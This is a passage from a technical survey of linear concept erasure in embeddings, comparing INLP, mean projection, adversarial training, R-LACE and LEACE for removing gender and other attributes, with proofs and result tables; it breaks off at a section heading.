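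*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives another, geometric reason why SVMs miss the difference between the means. If a flat boundary can separate the two groups, the SVM's direction depends only on the points at their edges, however unevenly the points further inside are spread. Projecting out this direction guarantees only that every linear classifier will make at least one mistake.

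Mean projection, an alternative to INLP, directly removes the difference between the group means. On the GloVe words, one projection lowered the accuracy of a two-class linear classifier to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection used two directions and lowered accuracy to about 34%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. INLP needed 12 rounds for a similar result. *LEACE* later proved in general that linear guardedness holds exactly when all the class means are equal.

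INLP can remove more directions than necessary because each round uses the best predictor of the labels to choose a direction. In 2022 Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that INLP removes the best possible set of directions if each round instead chooses the direction with the greatest covariance with the labels, as an older statistical method called partial least squares does.

### What the number of rounds measures

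In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues took their results to mean that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. Their experiments on biographies used up to 300 classifiers, so INLP can indeed run for hundreds of iterations. But according to the regression argument, much of what the later classifiers find may be left over from imperfect earlier projections rather than a separate way of encoding gender.

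Follow-up work in 2022 supports this second reading. On the same GloVe data, without the neutral words, Ravfogel and colleagues found a single direction whose removal brought linear accuracy almost to 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 dimensions. They contrasted this result with their earlier hypothesis. Several perpendicular classifiers can still each predict gender, but that does not mean an eraser has to remove all of their directions.

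Jin and colleagues go further and argue that the number of rounds is not a property of the concept, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies. In one calculation, they used eight-dimensional vectors from which removing two dimensions was always enough. INLP-style erasure, which removes one direction at a time, stopped after two when they only rotated the original coordinates. They then mixed the coordinates in 200 other reversible ways, which neither lost nor added information, and each time the procedure removed all eight dimensions. They ran it until the covariance was exactly zero, and they acknowledge that a practical stopping rule may end sooner because the leftover signal can be very weak. They don't dispute that INLP produces linearly guarded vectors.

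The number of rounds also depends on the task and on when the user chooses to stop. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, ran INLP until accuracy fell below 10%, which never took more than three rounds. INLP is still used as a baseline, and *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026) includes it alongside LEACE.

### The gain in word similarity

Ravfogel and colleagues found that word vectors scored better after INLP on four benchmarks that correlate the vectors' similarity with human ratings, even though INLP removes much more than it has to. The table also includes Haghighatkhah and colleagues' results for mean projection.

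| Benchmark | Original | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

Ravfogel and colleagues called the improvement surprising, since a projection can only lose information. They suggested that many words might have a gender component that doesn't affect how people judge similarity, but they didn't test this. In 2022 Ravfogel and colleagues reported no significant change on SimLex-999, with a score of 0.399 before INLP and 0.395 after. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because they ran only one round and used a different correlation coefficient.

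Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the explanation. They tracked the SimLex-999 score round by round and found that most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance accuracy. They then replaced INLP's directions with random ones, sampled to favor directions in which the vectors vary more. Thirty-five random projections raised the score from 0.373 to an average of 0.447 without targeting gender. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478, and the range of results across 500 runs included INLP's 0.489. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions, so it is poor evidence that removing gender improves word vectors.

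After 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues no longer found a significant association between first names and career, mathematics or science words on WEAT, the word-association test. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tracked the three scores through the rounds and found that they fell within the first two to four, rose again, and then dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. One ended with a bias in the opposite direction. Random projections after a single mean projection had broadly similar effects, so the late drop is not good evidence that INLP was still removing gender bias.

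The extra rounds also disturbed words unrelated to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words and judged that INLP did the words no significant harm. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted the changes and found that INLP had replaced 43 of those 120 neighbours, while mean projection had replaced 8. Many of the replacements were harmless, such as "couches" replacing "sitting" as a neighbour of "couch". INLP replaced a larger share of the neighbours of first names, 56 of 66. The closest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia".

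## Erasure as a game between a projection and a classifier

INLP picks each direction by how well a classifier can predict the concept along it. A more direct method would pick the edit that makes even the best classifier do badly. This is harder to compute because changing the edit changes which classifier is best, so the method has to adjust the two together. Adversarial training already did this with whole neural networks before Ravfogel and colleagues applied the idea to projections in R-LACE.

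### Adversarial training

The technique came to fairness research from domain adaptation, the problem of getting a model to work on data unlike its labelled training data. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, gave the example of synthetic images, which come with plentiful labels but differ from real ones. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a vector, a label predictor classifies the image from that vector, and a domain classifier predicts from the same vector which of the two collections the image came from. Training revolves around one quantity:

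E = (loss of the label predictor) − λ × (loss of the domain classifier)

The extractor and the label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The extractor therefore learns vectors that help to recognise the image but don't reveal its origin. The number λ sets the weight on hiding the origin.

Standard training software only minimises, so Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. Vectors pass forward through the layer unchanged. The gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should change, is multiplied by −λ on its way back to the extractor. The same training step then improves the domain classifier and changes the extractor to make the classifier worse.

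Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, put a sensitive attribute such as gender in the place of the image's origin. They named *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which also uses gradient reversal, as their inspiration, and traced adversarial learning itself back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. Their loss has three terms:

L = αC + βD + γE

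Here C is the error in reconstructing the input from the representation, D is high when the adversary (the classifier for the attribute) does well, and E is the error on the main task. The adversary maximises L and the rest of the network minimises it. Without C and E, a constant representation would be a perfect solution.

Edwards and Storkey also proved why defeating an adversary should make decisions fairer. Suppose a classifier gives positive decisions to 60% of men and 45% of women. That classifier could also serve as a crude gender predictor, so its 15-point gap can't exceed that of the best adversary of the same type. If the best adversary fails, every classifier of that type must give men and women positive decisions at nearly the same rate.

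They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, and on hospital records, predicting whether a patient would be readmitted. On both, it gave better trade-offs between accuracy and equal treatment than an earlier method based on clustering, across most of the range. But they found the training unstable. The encoder gets only weak gradients from an adversary that is too good, and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They had no proof that the process converges, and the fairness bound applies to the best possible adversary, which may be better than the one training produces.

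### A fresh classifier recovers the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much this matters. They trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment, using emojis as labels, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They tried to remove the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's output using an adversary with gradient reversal. The race labels were guessed automatically from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. The data was balanced for each attribute, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

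After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, close to chance, but the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
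|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training did remove some information, most of it about race. For gender and age, it made little difference.

An adversary with chance accuracy shows only that one particular set of weights fails. Each training step changes the encoder to make those weights less accurate, which can leave the information in a form that other weights could detect. Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising, looked for causes, and ruled out overfitting. If the encoder had learned to remove the attributes only from its training tweets, an attacker would have failed on those tweets, but attackers trained on 90% of them recovered the attributes from the other 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Rare words may be part of the explanation, because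 the encoder gets few chances to adjust its treatment of them. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were evenly split.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, several values of λ, and up to ten adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task, and with λ at 5 its sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. They advised checking every adversarially trained encoder with a separately trained attacker. *BLIND* (2022), a later paper on removing bias, describes its own attempt at adversarial training as "highly unstable and impractical".

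### A game restricted to projections

R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the contest but makes both sides much simpler. The vectors x₁, …, x_N are fixed and nobody retrains the model that produced them. The classifier is linear, with weights θ, and the only edit allowed is an orthogonal projection P that removes at most k of the D dimensions. The objective is

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ))

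where yₙ is the concept label of the nth vector and ℓ is the loss. The function g⁻¹ turns the classifier's score into a prediction. In linear regression it leaves the score unchanged, and in logistic regression it converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A solution is a pair (θ, P) such that no other weights would lower the loss and no other projection would raise it. Ravfogel and colleagues call the projection the adversary, whereas the earlier work used that word for the classifier.

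The permitted projections have the form

P = I − WᵀW, with WWᵀ = I

where the k rows of W are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the removed subspace. The limit on k does the work that the reconstruction term did for Edwards and Storkey. Without it, the projection could map every vector to zero. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest k for which the loss reaches its maximum, since every further dimension removed risks collateral damage.

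INLP solves only half of this problem, because it minimises the loss over θ but does not maximise it over projections.

The formulation had precedents. Haghighatkhah and others described a similar strategy in 2021 as a problem of "maximizing inseparability", as Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out in a later paper. Ravfogel and colleagues cite the 2021 work for its proofs about support vector machines. They also cite a 2019 study by Sadeghi and colleagues of a linear game in which the edit could be any linear map. Such a map is more powerful than a projection but harder to interpret.

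### An exact solution for linear regression

For linear regression, the game has a solution that anyone can write down. As before, let the rows of X be the vectors and y the column of labels, with the averages subtracted from both, and let c = Xᵀy be their covariance, up to a constant factor. The squared error of a regression on the projected vectors is

‖y − XPθ‖² = ‖y‖² − 2θᵀPc + ‖XPθ‖²

No projection can raise the regression's minimum error above ‖y‖², because setting θ to zero, which predicts the average label, always gives an error of ‖y‖². The question is which projections reach this bound.

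If Pc = 0, the middle term disappears. The last term is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so removing c is enough to keep the error at or above ‖y‖² for every θ.

It is also necessary. If Pc is not zero, the regression can use the weights θ = εPc, where ε is a small positive number. The error becomes

‖y‖² − 2ε‖Pc‖² + ε²‖XPc‖²

For small enough ε, the second term outweighs the third and the error falls below ‖y‖². So any successful projection must remove c, and the one that removes nothing else is

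P = I − ccᵀ / (cᵀc)

When each label is a single number, removing one dimension is always enough, no matter how many dimensions the vectors have or how many of them help predict the label.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a second exact solution, for partial least squares, where the best projection removes the k leading eigenvectors of XᵀyyᵀX. With a single column of labels, this matrix is ccᵀ, where c = Xᵀy. Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is c, so both solutions remove the same direction.

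Logistic regression, the natural choice when the concept is a category, was harder. For labels of 0 and 1, the best weights have to satisfy

Σ (yₙ − σ(θᵀPxₙ)) Pxₙ = 0

where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score into a probability. The unknown weights sit inside an exponential for every example, so in general no formula gives θ in terms of P. That makes it impossible to substitute the best classifier into the objective and then solve for the projection, and Ravfogel and colleagues turned to a numerical search. *LEACE* proved a year later that removing the covariance is enough for logistic regression too, by an argument that never needs the best weights.

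### From projections to the Fantope

A numerical search runs into a problem with the set of projections, which is that it isn't convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so a search can move in a straight line from any member to any other without leaving the set. In two dimensions, one projection removes the horizontal entry of every vector and another removes the vertical entry:

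P₁ = [0 0; 0 1], P₂ = [1 0; 0 0]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) Their average multiplies every vector by one half. Applying it twice multiplies every vector by one quarter, so it isn't a projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore enlarged the set to its convex hull, called the Fantope, which consists of all the projections of the right rank and all their weighted averages. Its members are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. (The published formula has k, which is the sum for the complementary matrix I − P.) An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along a particular direction. A true projection has k eigenvalues of 0, for the directions it removes, and D − k eigenvalues of 1. The other members can shrink a direction without removing it.

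The relaxed problem is not in general a convex–concave game, a type that is generally well-behaved, although Ravfogel and colleagues described it as one because they took the set of projections to be the only source of non-convexity. For such a game, the classifier's lowest achievable loss would have to be a concave function of P, so that its value at the average of two matrices is at least the average of its two values. If only the horizontal entry carries the concept, P₁ erases the concept and P₂ leaves the classifier as good as it was. Their average halves every vector, which a classifier can undo by doubling its weights. The loss is therefore as low as with P₂, whereas concavity would require it to be at least halfway between the losses with P₂ and P₁. A linear classifier that is free to choose its weights can compensate for any shrinking of a direction short of removing it.

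The case for R-LACE therefore rests on how well the search works in practice.

### The search

The algorithm starts from random weights and a random matrix and then repeats three steps:

1. With P fixed, take a gradient step on θ that lowers the classifier's loss.
2. With θ fixed, take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest member of the Fantope.

The third step keeps the eigenvectors of P and changes the eigenvalues. It subtracts the same number γ from all of them, sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, and chooses γ so that the final eigenvalues add up to D − k. For example, suppose D is 3, k is 1 and a gradient step has produced the eigenvalues 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2. With γ = 0.05 they become 1, 0.85 and 0.15, which add up to D − k = 2.

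At the end, the algorithm rounds the matrix to a true projection by setting the D − k largest eigenvalues to 1 and the rest to 0. In the example, this would give 1, 1 and 0, which removes one direction completely. Rounding seems to change little in practice, though it could in principle undo much of what the search achieved. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran the search on word embeddings with k = 6, six eigenvalues of the matrix for the removed subspace were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0.

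Alternating steps may not converge, even in a convex–concave game, because the projection and the classifier can keep cycling. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledged this and saw that the loss did not converge smoothly. Their remedy resembles Elazar and Goldberg's attacker. At regular intervals (every 1,000 batches in the word-embedding experiment), they froze the projection, trained the classifier until it stopped improving, and recorded its loss. They kept the projection with the highest loss. This check takes little compute because the classifier is linear and the vectors never change, and it means that the choice of the final projection does not depend on a partly trained classifier.

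### How much gender remains

The first test used the male-biased and female-biased GloVe words from the 2020 experiments. R-LACE found a single direction whose removal lowers a linear classifier's accuracy almost to 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran R-LACE five times for each k from 1 to 20, and removing more than one dimension made no real difference.

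The single projection also weakened other traces of gender. K-means clusters matched the gender labels exactly before the projection and much less closely afterwards. On three versions of WEAT, the word-association test, the size of the bias fell from 1.57–1.69 to 0.77–0.80 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. One round of INLP reduced it only to 1.03–1.15, but INLP is meant to run for more than one round, so this comparison favours R-LACE.

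The damage to the vectors was small. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity, measured on SimLex-999, fell from 0.399 to 0.392. Ravfogel and colleagues also listed the three nearest neighbours of 15 random words, and only 3 of the 45 neighbours changed. For example, "meals" replaced "cooking" as a neighbour of "dishes".

The second test used online biographies labeled by gender and profession. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by BERT's last-layer vector for its special marker token, reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions with PCA, and fitted R-LACE on 100,000 of them. They did this for BERT as released ("frozen") and for a version fine-tuned to predict professions. They also fine-tuned BERT with an adversary and gradient reversal, the older way of removing a concept. The table shows how accurately a new classifier could still predict gender. Always guessing the more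 common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| Edit | Dimensions removed | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 96.89% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 54.59% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77% | 54.33% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 93.52% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 53.04% |
| Linear adversary during fine-tuning | – | – | 99.23% |
| Nonlinear adversary during fine-tuning | – | – | 99.57% |

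With R-LACE, removing one dimension lowered gender accuracy about as far as removing 100. The first round of INLP removes the direction of a classifier that is nearly always right, but gender accuracy barely fell because the frozen vectors still contain many other directions that predict gender almost as well. INLP eventually reached the baseline, but removing 100 dimensions from the frozen vectors also reduced profession accuracy considerably, while removing R-LACE's single dimension reduced it very little.

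The adversarially trained models did worst. The adversary's accuracy always ended training below 55%, which researchers commonly take as a sign that the concept is gone. A new classifier then predicted gender correctly about 99% of the time, more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers had reached only 56% to 63%. Ravfogel and colleagues noted the difference without explaining it. They reported a single configuration for each type of adversary, whereas Elazar and Goldberg had tried many, so a better-tuned adversary might have removed more. The result still confirms the earlier warning that an adversary's failure during training is no evidence of erasure.

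Ravfogel and colleagues erased concepts such as "smile", "beard" and "glasses" from photographs of faces, where the effect of removing a dimension is visible. They shrank each photograph to 50 by 50 grey pixels and treated it as a vector of 2,500 numbers. For each of the six concepts they tried, removing one dimension left a classifier's accuracy less than one percentage point above that of always guessing the more common label. The projection for "smile" blurred the area around the mouth. The projection for "glasses" put something like sunglasses on every face. A classifier then can't identify who was wearing glasses, because everyone appears to be, so erasure can succeed without making a concept look absent.

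R-LACE needed 50,000 iterations to find its one direction on GloVe. Mean projection needs no search, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection also removes the linear separability of the two groups. It removes the direction of c in the regression solution. *LEACE* repeated the test on frozen BERT and reports that R-LACE came close to chance accuracy with a small edit but took about a hundred times as long as the LEACE formula.

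## When no linear classifier can recover a concept

An adversary or a probe that fails to find a concept may be badly trained. *LEACE* instead uses a condition that can be checked without training. Linear predictors gain nothing from the vectors if and only if every group has the same mean vector. This holds for a particular definition of "gain", and researchers have used several that are not equivalent.

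### Accuracy, separability and loss

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues called a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the labels more accurately than always guessing the most common label. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is correct, not on how far its score is from the threshold.

A weaker goal is to stop a flat boundary from separating the groups perfectly. In *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) looked for a projection that does this for one property, such as colour, while keeping another, such as shape, perfectly separable. They showed that such a projection might not exist if even one combination of the properties is missing from the data. Even when the goal is met, a classifier may still label nearly every point correctly, because a single point on the wrong side of the boundary is enough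 to break perfect separation.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell evaluated classifiers by their predicted probabilities instead of their accuracy. They used cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The best constant guess gives each class its share of the data, for example 70% and 30%. They call a dataset guarded if the best classifier's cross-entropy is lower than the constant guess's by less than a chosen amount ε.

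*LEACE* extends this definition to every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and hinge loss (used in SVMs) are convex, but the number of mistakes is not. For a single example, it drops from 1 to 0 when the score crosses the threshold and then stays there.

Let X be the vector of a randomly chosen example and Z its label, one of k classes. A linear predictor gives each class a score, and together the scores are b + WX. X linearly guards Z if, for every non-negative convex loss ℓ and every choice of W and b,

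E[ℓ(b + WX, Z)] ≥ lowest possible E[ℓ(a, Z)] for a constant a

where E stands for the average over the data. *LEACE* phrases this as a worst case, in which no other vectors would be harder to predict from. The two versions are equivalent. A predictor can always set its weights to zero and get the loss of the best constant, and if all the vectors were identical it could do no better.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score how strongly vectors encode a concept by how far a trained probe's loss falls below that of the best constant guess. For a linear probe with a convex loss, linear guardedness means a score of zero.

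### Why equal means are enough, and why nothing less will do

*LEACE* proves that X linearly guards Z exactly when μᵢ = μ for every class i, where μᵢ is the mean vector of class i and μ is the mean of all the vectors.

Suppose first that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss.

1. Within class i, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. This is Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two predictions to any number.
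2. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for class i is b + Wμᵢ.
3. All the means equal μ, so this average is b + Wμ for every class.
4. The total loss is therefore at least that of a predictor that always outputs the constant b + Wμ, which cannot beat the best constant.

A linear predictor can do no better on the original vectors than it could if each vector were replaced by the mean of its class. If the class means are equal, this replacement puts all the vectors at one point.

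For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor for any convex loss. The argument needs this only for cross-entropy, where the best constant predictor gives class i the probability pᵢ. This is a linear predictor with all its weights set to zero. Since no linear predictor has a lower loss, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight must be zero at that point.

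For a single example, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score for class i is the predicted probability of that class minus Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is 1 if the example belongs to class i and 0 if it doesn't. A change in the weights changes the score in proportion to X. The average slope for the weights of class i is therefore

E[(pᵢ − Zᵢ)X] = pᵢμ − pᵢμᵢ

Since pᵢ is not zero, this vanishes only if μᵢ = μ. If the means differ, a small step from zero weights in the right direction will lower the loss.

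The first half covers every convex loss, while the converse uses only cross-entropy. Vectors that offer no advantage under cross-entropy therefore offer none under squared error or the SVM's loss. This makes the definition in *LEACE* no stricter than log-linear guardedness with ε = 0.

### Covariance, average scores and a test for any edit

The same condition can be written as a covariance. The cross-covariance matrix Σ has a row for each entry of X and a column for each class, and column i is

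E[XZᵢ] − E[X]E[Zᵢ] = pᵢ(μᵢ − μ)

Apart from the sign, this is the slope in the proof. All the means are equal exactly when the whole matrix is zero, so checking for guardedness takes one pass through the labelled data.

If all classes have the same mean, every linear predictor also gives them the same average score, because the average for class i is b + Wμᵢ. Conversely, if every linear predictor gives all classes the same average score, the class means must be equal, because one such predictor returns X unchanged and its average scores are the class means. *LEACE* calls this equality of average scores statistical parity. The term usually refers to decisions. In Edwards and Storkey's example, it means that equal shares of men and women receive a positive decision, which equal average scores do not guarantee.

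The covariance form leads to a test for any affine edit, meaning one that multiplies the vector by a matrix P and adds a constant b. The constant has no effect on covariances, so the cross-covariance after the edit is PΣ. An affine edit therefore produces linearly guarded vectors exactly when

PΣ = 0

or, put differently, when P sends every column of Σ to zero.

In the earlier example with two independent numbers S and N, the concept is the sign of S and the vectors are (S + N, N). The group means differ only in the first entry, so the columns of Σ are multiples of (1, 0). Setting the first entry to zero sends (1, 0) to (0, 0), so it passes the test. Removing the direction (1, −1), as the first round of INLP does, sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so it fails.

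The test also limits how many dimensions an eraser has to remove. The columns of Σ add up to zero, because the class means, weighted by their shares, average to μ. With k classes, at most k − 1 columns are therefore linearly independent. Erasing two genders requires removing one dimension, and erasing 18 parts of speech requires removing at most 17, no matter how many directions a classifier could use to predict them.

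The condition PΣ = 0 restricts only what P does to the columns of Σ, so many matrices satisfy it. *LEACE* also solves the separate problem of choosing the one that changes the vectors least.

### A classifier that is still right 87.5% of the time

The theorem does not limit accuracy. Suppose each vector has one entry and two groups are equally common. Every member of group A has the value 0. In group B, three quarters of the members have the value 1 and one quarter have the value −3. The mean of group B is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, the same as group A's, so the data is linearly guarded.

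Yet a classifier that labels every value above 0.5 as "B" correctly classifies all of group A and three quarters of group B, or 87.5% of the total. Training with a convex loss would never find this classifier. If logistic regression starts from a weight of zero and raises it slightly, the loss falls a little for each member of B at 1 and rises three times as much for each member at −3. There are a third as many members at −3, so the changes cancel. Because the loss is convex, raising the weight further only increases it. When we count mistakes instead, a point at −3 adds no more to the total than one just below the threshold.

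The gap can be even wider. If 99% of group B is at 1 and the remaining 1% is at −99, the means are again equal, and the same threshold classifies 99.5% of points correctly.

Vectors can also satisfy the accuracy definition without satisfying the one based on loss, so neither definition implies the other. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data, with half its members at 0 and half at 1, and all of group B is at 1. Among the points at 1, A outnumbers B by 45 to 10, so no classifier does better than always answering "A". But the mean is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and a predictor can lower its cross-entropy by giving B a higher probability at 1 than at 0. In practice, INLP's stopping test is closer to the loss definition than INLP's own definition suggests, because the test uses classifiers trained with a convex loss.

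*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out a similar gap for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. In the first example, the raw value x ranks a member of B above a member of A 75% of the time, but a fully trained logistic probe gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The theorem guarantees this result for any linearly guarded data, so a custodian learns nothing new when a probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser fails.

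The means are equal only in the sample used to fit the eraser. In new data, estimation error leaves a small difference between them. If the original signal was strong and the entries are first rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, the squared size of this difference grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. A probe may therefore beat chance on new examples, especially if the eraser was fitted on few labelled examples.

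As with INLP's stopping test, a dataset can pass as a whole while gender remains predictable within a single profession, because gender differences in opposite directions in different professions can cancel out in the overall means.

Equal means also don't prevent a nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept, except in special cases. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) proved one such case in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, they can differ only in their means. Once a projection has made the means equal, the two distributions are identical and no classifier can tell the groups apart.

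### Three methods that already passed the test

Before *LEACE*, three groups of researchers had developed methods that produce linearly guarded vectors, but none had proved that the vectors were guarded. Each group used a form of the right condition but had not proved what it implies for the loss of every linear predictor.

In the simplest case, mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) removed the difference between the two group means to make the two distributions look as similar as possible. They chose the mean because it is one of a distribution's most characteristic values. With k classes, the method removes k − 1 differences. They report that Zhang and colleagues independently developed almost the same method to study how the human brain responds to words.

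They also saw that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group, as the members at −3 do in the example. Their remedy, Tukey median projection, replaces the means with Tukey medians, which extend the idea of a median to points in many dimensions. The Tukey median is the location with the greatest depth, where depth is the smallest number of points on one side of any flat boundary through the location, counting points on the boundary. In the example, the two medians are 0 and 1, so the method removes a difference that mean projection would miss.

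After this projection, every linear classifier must make at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two medians' depths. This guarantee about accuracy is weak. For two groups of 7,500 words with 300-dimensional vectors, it comes to 25 mistakes among 15,000 words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proved that no method of choosing the direction can guarantee many more mistakes in the worst case. For groups of this size, some arrangements of points allow a classifier to make at most 25 mistakes whichever single direction is removed. A useful guarantee about accuracy therefore needs assumptions about the data. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation in 300 dimensions, so the researchers tested only mean projection.

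*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix of the vectors and labels. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the vector space and ranks them by how strongly the vectors vary with the labels along each. SAL removes the first k directions and keeps the rest, whereas canonical correlation analysis and similar methods keep the highest-ranked ones. SAL uses the smallest k for which the ratio of the first singular value to the largest remaining one exceeds a threshold set by the user.

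If k equals the rank of the matrix, the removed directions span its columns, so PΣ = 0 and the vectors are guarded. *LEACE* calls this version full-rank SAL. A smaller k leaves some covariance.

With two groups, the matrix has rank one and full-rank SAL is the same as mean projection. On the GloVe gender data, however, removing one direction unexpectedly left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and only removing a second lowered it to 50.2%. Shao and colleagues' derivation assumes that all averages are zero. The result would make sense if the calculation used the vectors and labels without subtracting their averages. The matrix's columns would then be proportional to the group means, and the first direction could mostly reflect what the two groups have in common. Removing both directions would send both means to zero, making them equal.

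Kleindessner and colleagues approached the problem through PCA, which can also compress vectors to fewer dimensions. They wanted a version, fair PCA, whose output carries no demographic information. Ideally, every function of the compressed vectors would be statistically independent of the group, but sometimes no projection achieves that. They therefore relaxed the requirement in two ways, considering only linear functions and requiring zero covariance with the group instead of independence.

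The relaxed problem is easy to solve. With two groups, Fair PCA computes c, the covariance between the vectors and the labels, and then runs ordinary PCA within the directions perpendicular to c. With more groups, it uses one covariance vector per group. Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion that considers only people who truly belong to the positive class, so to aim for it, Fair PCA computes c from those people alone.

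Kleindessner and colleagues showed that their condition holds exactly when the groups have equal means after the projection, but they drew a conclusion about classifiers only for the normal distributions described above. Jensen's inequality extends that conclusion to linear predictors on any data. For two groups, fair PCA also reduces to mean projection if it keeps all the dimensions except one. It usually keeps far fewer, so it also discards information unrelated to the concept.

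### One mean projection against 35 rounds of INLP

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the 2020 word-embedding experiments with mean projection. A single projection brought two-class linear accuracy on the GloVe words to 50.6%, which the theorem alone could not guarantee. Real word vectors are evidently unlike the example with a threshold at 0.5, at least along the directions a trained classifier finds. The table compares the other traces of gender and the disturbance to first names after one mean projection and after 35 rounds of INLP.

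| Measure | One mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy of a small neural network | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Agreement between k-means clusters and gender | 0.53% | 0.67% |
| Correlation of professions' bias with their neighbours' | 0.745 | 0.734 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 0.110 | −0.310 |
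| Changed neighbours of first names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |

On the first three measures, 34 additional rounds brought almost no improvement. The neural network did slightly worse after the single projection than after INLP, although neither method targets nonlinear classifiers. INLP's lower scores on two of the WEAT tests aren't evidence of more thorough erasure, since random projections can have a similar effect. Mean projection gave first names 24 new neighbours, 14 of which were other first names, while most of INLP's replacements were not regularly spelled names.

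For occupation prediction from biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed one mean projection for each of the 28 occupations, using the average vectors of men's and women's biographies in that occupation. INLP used between 100 and 300 classifiers. Mean projection gave higher accuracy with FastText and BERT vectors, and INLP gave higher accuracy with bag-of-words vectors, but the difference was at most two percentage points. The remaining TPR gap was smaller after mean projection for FastText and bag-of-words vectors, but larger for BERT, at 0.083 compared with 0.065 after INLP.

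## LEACE and the smallest edit that erases a concept

Mean projection, full-rank SAL and fair PCA all satisfy the condition PΣ = 0, but so does an edit that sends every vector to the same point. *LEACE* finds the affine edit that satisfies the condition and changes the vectors least. A formula gives this edit directly, so there is no need to run a search or train a classifier. *LEACE* appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, who co-wrote it, had also worked on R-LACE.

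### Deriving the formula

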